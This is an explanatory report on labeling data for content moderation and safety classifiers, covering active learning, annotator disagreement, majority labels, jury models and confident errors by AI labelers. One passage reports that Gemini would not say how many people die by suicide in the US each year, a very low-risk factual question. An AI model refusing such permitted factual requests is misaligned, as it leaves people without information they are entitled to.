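For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this left more training data and reduced the bias against images of women.

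The DALL·E 3 team also used a small number of human labels to correct the labels on a far larger set. To train a classifier to catch sexual images that the generator produced, the team had labeled images by whether their prompts looked unsafe. Many labels were wrong, because an unsafe prompt can still produce a safe picture. A Microsoft service scored the images, and people checked 1,024 of them, sampled evenly across the ranking, to choose the cutoff score for relabeling the whole set. With the corrected labels, the classifier caught 24 of 64 especially hard images, up from 7, and its false alarm rate on another test fell from 16.9% to 9.6%.

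### Google's expert labels for unsafe ads

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a more ambitious use of active learning at Google Ads. They replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with a few hundred expert labels for two kinds of unsafe ad, and one of the two models they tested then agreed with experts much more often.

The procedure starts with a language model that has not been trained for the task. Given a description of clickbait, for example, the model labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign. Software then groups the "clickbait" ads into clusters of similar ads and does the same with the "benign" ones. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the software finds pairs of ads that are nearly alike but have opposite labels, and experts label both. If there are too many pairs, experts start with those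 that cover more of the collection, which keeps the selection varied.

The team splits the expert labels at random, using one part to train the model and the other to test it. The improved model then labels the ads again. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving. Google uses kappa to measure agreement because precision and recall require a correct label for each ad, and even policy experts disagree about some of them.

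| Kappa with experts | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, crowd labels → expert labels | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.38 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels → expert labels | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

The reported gain of 55–65% comes from the larger model, which has 3.25 billion parameters. Its kappa rose by 0.20 on the easier task and 0.15 on the harder one. These are big improvements, but the model still agreed with experts slightly less than the crowd workers did, and it stopped improving well short of the experts' agreement with each other.

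Agreement barely changed for the smaller model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. It reached the same level with a few hundred labels as with 100,000, which would save money, but better examples could not overcome whatever else was limiting it. Both models are tiny by current standards. Krause and Chang mention reductions of up to 10,000-fold, the figure in their title, in production systems with larger models, but they give no agreement scores for those systems.

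The experts' workload was also larger than the training numbers suggest. Google reports 250 training examples for the harder task and 400 to 450 for the easier one, but experts also labeled roughly 150 and 250 test examples. Two experts rated each example, so they made about 800 judgments for the harder task and 1,300 for the easier one. That is still about a hundredth of the number of crowd labels, although an expert's time costs more.

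The experiment doesn't isolate how much of the gain came from choosing the right ads, because Google changed the labelers at the same time. The share of violations also rose from about 5% to about 40%, so a model would see about 160 violations in 400 selected ads, compared with about 20 in 400 ads from the crowd-labeled set. A comparison with expert labels on randomly chosen ads would have separated these effects. The test items also came from the selected pairs, so the scores are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary ads.

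Krause and Chang report that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' agreement with each other exceeds a kappa of 0.8. The harder task improved at 0.78, so this is more of a rule of thumb than a strict minimum. The threshold is hard to meet on borderline content, where experts can disagree because the policy leaves room for different values.

### How selective labeling goes wrong

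Active learning uses a model's current scores to find its weaknesses, which works badly if the first model is poor. Suppose 20 of 10,000 posts contain threats written in a code that appears in none of the starting examples. The classifier gives each of them a 2% chance of being harmful, so uncertainty sampling skips them and selects posts near 50%. Comparing several classifiers trained on the same examples may not help either, because they could all give these posts 2%.

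Google's procedure has the same weakness. Experts see a pair of similar ads only if the model has given them opposite labels. If the model marks every ad of some type benign, those ads never form a pair, so experts don't see them. Krause and Chang acknowledge that the first model catches few of the true violations.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find such rare items. A developer would have to label about 1,400 of the 10,000 posts to have a 95% chance of including even one of the 20. With much less work, the developer could ask someone who knows the code for a few examples, add them to the starting set, and then use a similarity search like OpenAI's to look for the rest.

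Sometimes the collection leaves out what makes an item harmful. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) worked at Google on ads that become offensive only next to a particular search query. If the collection lists ads without the queries, no selection rule can find the offensive combinations, even though this looks like a good case for active learning because examples are rare and human labels are costly.

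Another problem is that uncertainty sampling can keep selecting contested items. If the policy doesn't settle whether graphic accounts of recovering from self-harm are acceptable, and reviewers split evenly, a well-trained classifier should give such posts 50%. Their entropy will then be the highest possible, whether there are 10 labels or 1,000. More labels won't improve the classifier's predictions for these posts, so the money would be better spent on clarifying the policy. BALD can help because it gives a post a low score when every classifier puts it at 50%. Google's practice of comparing the model with the experts' own agreement also helps, because it shows when more labels are unlikely to increase agreement.

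The examples chosen for labeling also aren't representative of the data. Fewer than 1% of the ads Google serves are clickbait, but about 40% of the examples it selected were violations. A model trained on such a set may overestimate the probability that ordinary ads are harmful, and anyone who used the set to estimate how common violations are would get a figure far too high.

A developer can correct for this by selecting items at random with unequal but known chances. If *q* is an item's chance of selection, its label gets a weight of

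*w* = 1 / *q*

A borderline post with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as 10 posts, while an ordinary one with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000. This weighting fails if the developer takes only the top 50 posts, because every other post then has no chance of selection and no weight can represent it. The DALL·E 2 weights had the same limit. The selected labels may also become less useful when the model is replaced, since they reflect what the old model was unsure about and the new one may have different weaknesses.

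### Does selection beat random sampling?

The most useful recent test on a subjective task suggests only a small advantage, if any. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) studied hostility toward immigrants in comments on the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. Labelers had to separate hostility toward people from criticism of immigration policy, a distinction on which reasonable readers differ.

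The researchers started with about 278,000 comments and used a language model to keep the 26,000 or so that discussed immigration. Six crowd workers labeled 5,000 of these. Each simulated run of active learning began with 30 labeled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, for 530 in total. The researchers compared random selection with four other rules for choosing comments, including entropy, BALD and core-set selection. They tested these on four small language models and repeated every run ten times.

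None of the rules reliably beat random selection. Entropy came closest, with the best average score over the ten rounds in 11 of 12 combinations of model and label source, but its lead was small. The score was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments. With human labels, entropy's final score was 0.2 to 2.6 points higher than random selection's, but with labels from GPT-5.2, it ranged from 2.6 points lower to 1.9 points higher.

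Cheap AI labels made a bigger difference. These are the results for ModernGBERT, the model on which entropy helped most with human labels:

| Training labels | Labeling cost | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random | $44 | 0.677 |
| 530 human, chosen by entropy | $44 | 0.703 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.726 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 |

The full set of GPT-5.2 labels worked better than 3,800 human labels for three of the four models, even though crowd workers had disagreed with 39% of GPT-5.2's hostile labels. GPT-5.2's labels were more useful when it answered two separate questions instead of a single overall one: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed them negatively. With 3,800 labels, using separate questions raised macro F1 by 1.8 to 5.0 points, a larger gain than entropy selection gave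 with human labels.

This setting makes it hard for active learning to show an advantage. The topic filter had already removed about 90% of the comments, so active learning had less opportunity to find rare relevant items, which is one of the things it does best. The human training labels were also noisy. Each came from one crowd worker, and on comments that several workers labeled, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.47, far below the 0.8 that Google recommends. Active learning might do better with expert labels or an unfiltered collection, but a simulation on one German dataset can't show whether it would.

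Classifiers trained on AI labels tended to make more of their errors with high confidence. Those trained on human labels had more than 90% confidence in 2–14% of their errors, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open model. A platform that sends low-confidence posts to people would therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on AI labels. GPT-5.2 also labeled comments about border control hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 showed the same tendency, so buying more labels from either model would repeat that error.

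Hakimi and colleagues could see this only because they had human labels to compare with, and they conclude that people remain essential for evaluation even where AI supplies the training labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how Pinterest's experts curate a stable gold set, which the company uses to check both its larger human teams and its language models. A gold set made only of items a model was unsure about would be a poor one, because it would leave out the model's confident errors.

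## Why people disagree about borderline cases

A gold set is only useful for checking a model if the people who labeled it could agree on the labels. They often can't agree on borderline items, and the remedy depends on why. A second opinion helps if the first reviewer was careless, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement if the two reviewers want different things from the policy.

### Does disagreement peak near the line?

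In one sense it has to. If a share *q* of people call an item harmful, the chance that two people picked at random will disagree about it is

2*q*(1 − *q*)

which is 50% when opinion splits evenly and about 10% when 95% of people agree. Anyone who defines a borderline item as one with a middling average rating will therefore find disagreement there. A fair test has to fix how severe each item is in some other way, before asking people about it.

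In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite thousands of prompts at 11 levels of harm, from 0 (benign) to 1 (plainly harmful). They chose 150 of the rewrites, and 100 people rated every one. Ratings differed most between people at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided people asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The study provides little evidence about the extremes, because the team deliberately chose mostly middling prompts and only about 1% (one or two prompts) from each end of the scale.

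*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) introduces AIMS, a dataset made up only of hard cases. Its 1,275 prompts come from WildGuardMix, an existing collection of prompts with safety labels, and were ones that three small classifiers had given an average probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Six university students labeled the prompts "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful", and wrote a sentence on what each user wanted.

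At least two students labeled each of 225 prompts. Most of their disagreements were between neighboring categories, but "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbors too, so some of these disagreements could be about whether a prompt was safe or harmful. When the researchers reduced the four categories to safe and harmful, kappa was 0.55. If the students used those two labels about equally often, they disagreed about whether a prompt was safe or harmful in about 22% of comparisons. Ferrao and colleagues nevertheless take the results to mean that such disagreements were rare.

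The students' labels matched WildGuardMix's on 72% of prompts. Many mismatches involved adversarial prompts, which disguise a request, for example as fiction or role-play. The students overturned a "safe" label on 18.7% of adversarial prompts, compared with 7.0% of other prompts.

AIMS shows that a prompt that is borderline for a classifier can be clear to people. In about 40% of comparisons, both students chose "completely harmful" or both chose "completely safe" for a prompt that the classifiers had rated about equally likely to be harmful or safe. AIMS contains no clear cases for comparison, so it can't show that people disagree more on borderline cases.

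Chatbots also vary most on questions of intermediate risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a study by the research organization RAND in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were largely consistent on questions about suicide that researchers had rated very high or very low risk, and less consistent on those rated in between. There were exceptions even among the very low-risk questions, where Gemini would not say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year.

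### Severe content that still divides people

The best counterexample is *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including potential harm, empathy and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. They had detailed descriptions of every score and 90 minutes of joint practice.

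They still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

The psychiatrists' scores differed most when the user's condition was severe and least when it was moderate, which is nearly the reverse of what the margin claim predicts. Among the types of risk, scores differed most for answers about hallucinations and suicide, and least for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gaps are small, though. The average deviation was 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD.

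"Severe" here describes the user's situation, but the psychiatrists were rating the chatbot's answer, which can be borderline even when the user is in great danger. The study is therefore evidence against assuming that answers on grave topics are easy to judge, but it doesn't show that experts disagree about plainly dangerous answers. A platform that auto-labeled the gravest conversations because they seemed clearest would be automating the ones on which these experts disagreed most.

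A second apparent counterexample is weaker because it largely reflects a classifier rating swear words as too toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared people's judgments of online comments with scores from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google. Agreement was highest for comments with low scores and only 51% for those in the highest band. Of the comments behind that mismatch, 82% contained profanity that people did not find toxic.

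People seem to agree more easily that something is acceptable than that it is harmful. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of about 24,000 tweets in which a majority of labelers called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all the labelers called only 1.3% hate speech. About three-quarters of the tweets that a majority called hateful therefore had at least one dissenter. The paper also cites a popular Reddit forum whose expert moderators disagreed with one another on 29% of removed posts.

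### Four causes and what would settle each

Two reviewers who give different verdicts on the same post may be doing so for quite different reasons.

| Cause | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A tired reviewer clicks "acceptable" on a threat | Asking again, or asking more people |
| Missing context | A comment attacks "these people" without saying who they are | Showing the rest of the conversation |
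| Unclear policy | The rules on self-harm don't mention stories of recovery | Clarifying the rule |
| Differing values | One reviewer puts vulnerable readers first, another the writer's freedom to describe what happened | Someone with authority choosing |

Adding reviewers reduces careless errors but doesn't resolve sincere disagreement. If each reviewer independently makes a slip on 10% of items, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% and a majority of five on 0.9%. If nobody slips, but 60% of reviewers sincerely consider a post harmful and 40% don't, a majority of five will still return the minority's verdict about 32% of the time. A panel of 101 reduces this to about 2% and measures the split more precisely, but 40% of reviewers still think the majority's verdict is wrong.

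Gordon and colleagues found a way to estimate how much of the disagreement is carelessness or wavering. The Jigsaw dataset, a large collection of online comments with toxicity ratings, includes about 100,000 cases in which someone rated the same comment more than once. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, the chance that two of their answers conflict is

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

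Raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments that 55–60% of people called toxic, which implies that any single rating had about an 18% chance of differing from the rater's own usual judgment. Removing that much noise shifts the estimated split on a comment from 60–40 to about 65–35, so most of the disagreement between raters remains.

Missing context is harder to measure. The AIMS students had to infer what a user wanted from the prompt alone. The psychiatrists saw a single exchange, and one pointed out that nobody knew how isolated the user was or what the user had access to, although both affect the risk. Even when a platform can show reviewers more of a conversation, they still can't observe the user's circumstances at home.

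Disagreement caused by an unclear policy can easily be mistaken for a clash of values. The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a chatbot had made its limits clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 because those answers did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for an answer to recommend professional help without claiming to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2.

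Jafari and colleagues call this a conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve, which seems only half right. If the instructions had said whether an explicit reminder was required, the two psychiatrists could have given nearly identical scores the next day. They might still have disagreed about whether the rule was wise, but that would be one disagreement to take up with whoever writes the rules, instead of 163 conflicting labels.

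More structured instructions may also reduce disagreement about suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared AI judges with clinicians who used a set rubric. In 4.5% of 1,350 pairs of ratings, the clinician rated the potential for harm as high and the AI did not. In another 3.9%, only the AI rated it as high. The rubric alone can't explain these low figures, because most ratings were far from the threshold for high potential for harm and the task differed from the psychiatrists'.

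A platform could separate the causes by asking the same reviewers again, then showing them more context, then clarifying the rule and having them relabel. Any disagreement that remains is probably about values. None of these studies took all three steps, so nobody can say what share of borderline disputes each cause explains.

### Who disagrees with whom

Google's DICES dataset gives chatbot developers unusually detailed evidence on this. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They discarded 19 raters for careless work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 still disagreed a great deal. They called conversations safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were otherwise unsure.

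*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. These groups had only 23 and 25 members, and the researchers chose the example to illustrate their point, so the gap is probably larger than usual. But carelessness is unlikely to explain it, because the researchers had already removed careless raters.

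In a larger set of 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found that race, gender and age affected ratings more in combination than separately. Every group reacted to more harmful conversations, but South Asian and Indigenous raters reacted most strongly, so gaps between groups can widen as content gets worse. The finding about Indigenous raters is tentative because there were only 10 of them.

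Personal experience can make people more or less likely to judge content harmful. In *PluriHarms*, people who had encountered more toxicity online rated prompts as more harmful. Homan and colleagues report that in the 2021 toxicity study, which had 17,280 raters, LGBTQ+ people were more likely to call a post toxic, but people who often saw others being attacked were less likely to.

Raters' backgrounds also explain much less of the disagreement than these examples suggest. In *PluriHarms*, the features of a prompt, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% once the researchers allowed traits to combine. The prompts varied so widely that raters' traits could explain only a limited share of the variation. Still, a company that relied on a demographically balanced panel to capture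 the range of opinion would miss most of the differences between individuals.

Expertise doesn't remove disagreement. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages they checked. In a separate study, three psychiatrists with similar training described different priorities in interviews. The first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, the second whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third whether it would suit people from different cultures. With only three participants, the study can't show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, but it shows that qualified people can reach opposite verdicts for reasons they can defend.

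Experts and the public can also differ as groups. In DICES, a trust and safety expert labeled each conversation, and a panel of five colleagues checked the label. This expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%. Part of the gap may come from the policy, which the experts help write and which also counted things like promoting a brand as violations. An ordinary reader might not consider it unsafe for a chatbot to recommend a shoe.

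### What a majority label hides

Developers usually turn several people's verdicts into one label by taking the majority, and then count a model as right when it matches. The score can look excellent while many people disagree with the model. Suppose 10 people rate each of 100 comments:

| Comments | Raters who find each toxic | Majority label | "Toxic" verdicts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 of 10 | Toxic | 40 |
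| 20 | 2 of 10 | Acceptable | 40 |
| 75 | 0 of 10 | Acceptable | 0 |

A classifier that matches every majority label flags the first five comments and has perfect precision and recall against those labels. Its scores are much lower against individual raters' verdicts. The raters gave 80 "toxic" verdicts, and 40 of them were on the comments it flags, so its recall is 50%. Those comments received 50 verdicts in total, so its precision is 80%.

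Gordon and colleagues made this calculation for the Jigsaw comments, after adjusting for raters' inconsistency. A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer had a precision of 77% and a recall of 49%. No real classifier could do much better, because when raters disagree about a comment, any single label contradicts some of them.

AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic item above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A real model scored 0.97 against majority labels and 0.73 against individuals' verdicts. The same adjustment barely affected a test of word meanings, where the imaginary classifier still agreed with people 99.7% of the time. When judging the credibility of news articles, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

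Whether this makes the original score misleading depends on what a platform wants to measure. One correct label per comment is reasonable for measuring how often the model applies a settled policy correctly, since people who dislike the policy don't make the model wrong. But the score greatly overstates how many users would accept the model's labels. User acceptance is the better fit for the Jigsaw dataset, because its raters were giving their own opinion of what was toxic.

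### Can a model find the contested cases?

If a model could predict which items will divide people, a platform could treat those items differently. A model's low confidence is a weak sign that people will disagree. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on four moderation datasets and found that their uncertainty rose as people disagreed more. But when a model chose a label that no person had given, the larger models were more confident in it than the smaller ones.

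In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tried to simulate this disagreement. They gave GPT-5.4 Nano five sets of instructions, focused respectively on harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each version wrote out its reasons and voted to keep or remove a comment. Software then measured how similar the reasons were. The researchers expected people to disagree most when the versions gave similar reasons but voted differently, since that could mean they interpreted the comment the same way but weighed it differently.

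They tested this on 1,000 comments from a hate-speech dataset that keeps each person's rating, and tried to pick out the quarter on which people disagreed most. Combining votes with the similarity of reasons gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the votes alone and 0.61 for a single model's stated confidence. The combined method's advantage vanished when all five versions had the same instructions, so the advantage depended on the difference in perspectives.

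Given one disputed comment and one ordinary one, the method ranks the disputed one higher 72% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. Its F1 score was 0.59. A method with that score could, for example, flag 250 comments, of which 148 are disputed, and leave another 102 disputed comments with the model. Flagging 250 comments by stated confidence, which had an F1 of 0.47, would find about 118 disputed ones, and choosing 250 at random would find about 62. The method could therefore help a platform decide which comments its reviewers should see first, but the platform could not assume that the rest were uncontroversial.

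The five versions split, with fewer than four voting the same way, on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so a platform that sent every split vote to people would send them about three-quarters of the queue. People disagreed more, on average, about the 41 comments on which the versions agreed for similar reasons than about the 197 on which the versions agreed for different reasons. With only 41 comments this may be chance, but it is a reason for caution about letting the model decide such cases alone, even though they look safest to automate.

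A simpler approach, a small classifier, did about as well, scoring 0.73. It used the same votes and reasons but also learned from 200 comments with known human disagreement. A platform that already collects several verdicts per item has the data to train one.

The method also doesn't show why people disagree, as Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge. In one of their examples, a comment says that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying everything "we" built. The versions focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, and those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. They could have split because their values conflict or because the comment doesn't make clear who "these people" are.

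The cause of a disagreement affects where the comment should go next, because a single reviewer can't settle a dispute about values. *Venire* (2024) describes a system for online communities that predicts which comments moderators will disagree about and sends those to a panel. In a simulation with toxicity ratings, choosing comments this way made decisions consistent much sooner than choosing them at random. A panel makes decisions more stable, but someone still has to choose its members.

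### Who should decide

Majority vote is the usual way to settle disagreements between labelers, but on questions of value the result depends on who is in the pool. On the lynching conversation, a pool of only the White raters would have called the chatbot's reply acceptable.

Instead of reducing people's judgments to a single label such as "unsafe", a developer can keep the whole distribution, recording that 61 of 104 people called a reply unsafe. A model trained on such records can learn to tell divisive items from clear ones. The records also let a developer apply different cutoffs to different harms, for instance by acting on a possible threat when only 30% of people see one. But a platform has to leave a post up or take it down, so someone still has to choose the cutoff.

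With *Jury Learning*, moderators choose explicitly whose judgments count. Its model predicts how each individual labeler would judge a new comment. The moderator specifies the jury's makeup, such as how many members should be women or belong to the group that a comment targets, and the system predicts that jury's verdict. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, moderators who tried it chose more diverse juries than the original pool of labelers, and this changed 14% of the decisions.

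In the lynching conversation, the verdict can depend on who is on the jury. At the rates in DICES, a jury of ten White and two Black members would on average cast five of its 12 votes for "unsafe". A jury of four White and eight Black members would cast seven, enough to flip the verdict. Using a jury therefore moves the argument from the comment to the jury's composition, where people can at least see it. But if demographic traits explain as little as they did in *PluriHarms*, a jury chosen by race and gender may represent those groups' opinions only roughly. The jurors' votes are also predictions, so nobody from those groups has read the comment.

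The fourth option is a policy owner, a named person or team that decides contested cases and answers for the result. In DICES, following the experts instead of the majority would change the verdict on about 119 of the 350 conversations, nearly always to "unsafe". Unlike a vote, a policy owner can give a reason, hear objections and apply the same answer to every similar case. The danger is that one team's values are imposed on everyone. Any of the three psychiatrists could have been the policy owner, and the chatbot would have learned to behave differently under each.

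For recurring contested cases, an owner who can see the distribution of ratings seems better than any of these methods alone. An owner who knows that 70% of Black raters objected to a reply can still allow it, but can later be asked why. Doing this for every item in a queue would take too long, so it suits kinds of cases rather than single posts. It can also lead to rewriting the policy. For other cases, where the disagreement is probably due to a rater's mistake, a majority vote of three or five raters takes less effort and is good enough.

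### If people disagree, are their labels worth having?

Low agreement also supports an argument for automation. If three psychiatrists with a detailed rubric can't agree, a developer may have little reason to pay for their labels when a model can supply consistent ones for much less.

A single label from a hurried crowd worker is weak evidence about a borderline item. The study of German TikTok comments found that a classifier trained on cheap AI labels could outperform one trained on noisy human labels.

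But labels can be useful even when agreement is only moderate. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model twice on the same AIMS prompts, once with the original WildGuardMix labels and once with the students' labels, whose kappa was 0.55. The average F1 score on other tests was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. Adding the students' one-sentence descriptions of what each user wanted raised it to 0.822. These gains are small and come from one experiment, but they suggest that a person's description of a hard case may help the model about as much as their label does.

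Another problem with the argument is that consistent labels are not necessarily accurate. If the developer had hired only one of the three psychiatrists, the labels would also have looked consistent, but they would not have shown that the other two disagreed. Using a model as the only labeler hides disagreement in the same way.

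## Errors that AI labelers make with high confidence

Any scheme that uses a model's confidence to choose items for human review will miss the items that the model mislabels with high confidence. Someone whose post is removed may appeal, but nobody appeals when a model approves a threat or adds a wrong label to a training set.

An AI labeler's accuracy can be far lower than its confidence. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (September 2026), Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev, a cheap commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of labels and gives each a probability. On a toxicity prediction task, only 61.1% of the labels it gave with at least 90% confidence were right. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev was at least 90% confident in 78% of its labels, but only 38.3% of those were right, barely more than the 37.1% for the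 whole task.

Those were two of its worst results. On the median task, 81.5% of its confident labels were right. Toxicity prediction was also hard for the 19 language models in the comparison. The best had a macro F1 of 63, compared with 50 for guessing.

The larger models differed greatly in how often they reported high confidence. On the median task, Claude Fable 5.1 gave at least 90% confidence to 19% of items, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it to 76%. Median accuracy on those items was 95% for Fable and 74% for Sol, so a cutoff that admits few errors from one model can admit many from another. It is also hard to predict which tasks will make a model's confidence unreliable. Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev's confidence to be especially unreliable when identifying features of Indian English, but Jev was better calibrated on that task than on a typical one.

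### Dialects and reclaimed slurs

Some confident errors come from words and grammar that a model has learned to associate with abuse. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested a widely used toxicity classifier on African American English and standard American English. On average, the classifier scored the African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". The classifier is old, but human labels may be part of the cause, and newer models learn from them too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which people were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its author's likely dialect.

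Reclaimed slurs are even harder to label. Members of a group that a slur targets may use it among themselves with pride or affection, while the same word from someone else can be an attack. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight models and Google's older Perspective classifier on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Agreement between the systems and members of the targeted communities, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly every system's agreement was worse than chance. The safety model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. This may be partly because its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, but platforms do consider such models for moderation.

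Asking the models again would not have exposed many of these errors. Three of them gave essentially identical explanations each time they saw a post, so their labels would have seemed near certain if confidence were measured by repeating the question.

Better instructions helped somewhat. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma in its policy that reclaimed language was not a violation, the model's F1 score for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The estimated probability of a violation fell by 13 points for reclaimed uses, but also by 6 points for hateful ones, so the model became more likely to miss real attacks.

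The "correct" labels in this test are uncertain too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) collected them from 21 members of the three communities. Agreement within each community was only 0.06 to 0.21 on a scale that, like kappa, puts chance at 0. Some of the disagreement between models and people is therefore over posts that community members also disagree about. That makes a confident label harder to defend, and it is hard to imagine all the reclaimed uses being harmful under any reading.

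A post's vocabulary seems to affect false alarms more than the group it mentions does. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, and most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared when the sentences were identical except for the group's name. But some older classifiers react to the name alone. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful statements about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, many of which simply contained the word "gay".

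### Languages with little training data

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages, using statements that native speakers had written or checked. Some were "implicit hate", which demeans a group without slurs or swear words. Others were harmless but resembled hate, such as a post quoting an insult to object to it. These are the results for two safety models, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard:

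| Language | Implicit hate missed by Qwen3Guard 8B | Implicit hate missed by PolyGuard | AUROC, small → 8B Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 0.7% | 0.73 → 0.84 |
| German | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.59 → 0.78 |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 15.9% | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77.1% | 40.0% | 0.54 → 0.54 |

PolyGuard missed fewer hateful statements partly because it flagged so much, including 57–69% of the harmless statements in every language. The last column shows how well Qwen3Guard ranked hateful statements above harmless ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The larger version was much better in nine languages but barely better in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between languages grew. Individual native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure, so the statements were not too ambiguous to judge.

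These models are small and were not built for this task, and two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems. Frontier models probably do better in both languages, though the results don't show by how much.

A fifth system, an open toxicity classifier, shows how a routing rule can miss these errors. Its typical score for a harmless statement was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, a language missing from its listed training data. A platform that sent people only statements scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 would remove a typical harmless Portuguese statement without human review.

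### Coded terms, missing context and disguised requests

A model can also confidently label a harmful post as harmless because it doesn't recognize what the words mean. A classifier made this kind of error when it gave the coded threats in the earlier example a 2% chance of being harmful. In tests on COVID-19 misinformation, *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found that language models detected less of it as the coded wording got heavier, although the meaning also became harder to recover. General guidance may help with terms that are too new for any list. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), three models were tested on 2,000 human-labeled posts from TikTok and Bluesky. They detected coded language better when given a description of the main ways people disguise meaning than without such guidance.

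The wording of a message can be clear without showing whether the message is harmful. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". The sender could be an older sibling planning a surprise present or an adult stranger grooming the child. A model that sees only the message has to give both cases the same label with the same confidence, so it must be wrong about one of them, however capable it is. The researchers know of no public test set with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, so nobody can say how common these errors are.

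A model can misuse context even when it is provided. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, the model MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. Its explanations stated that the post was quoting someone, then gave the quotation as a reason to flag the post.

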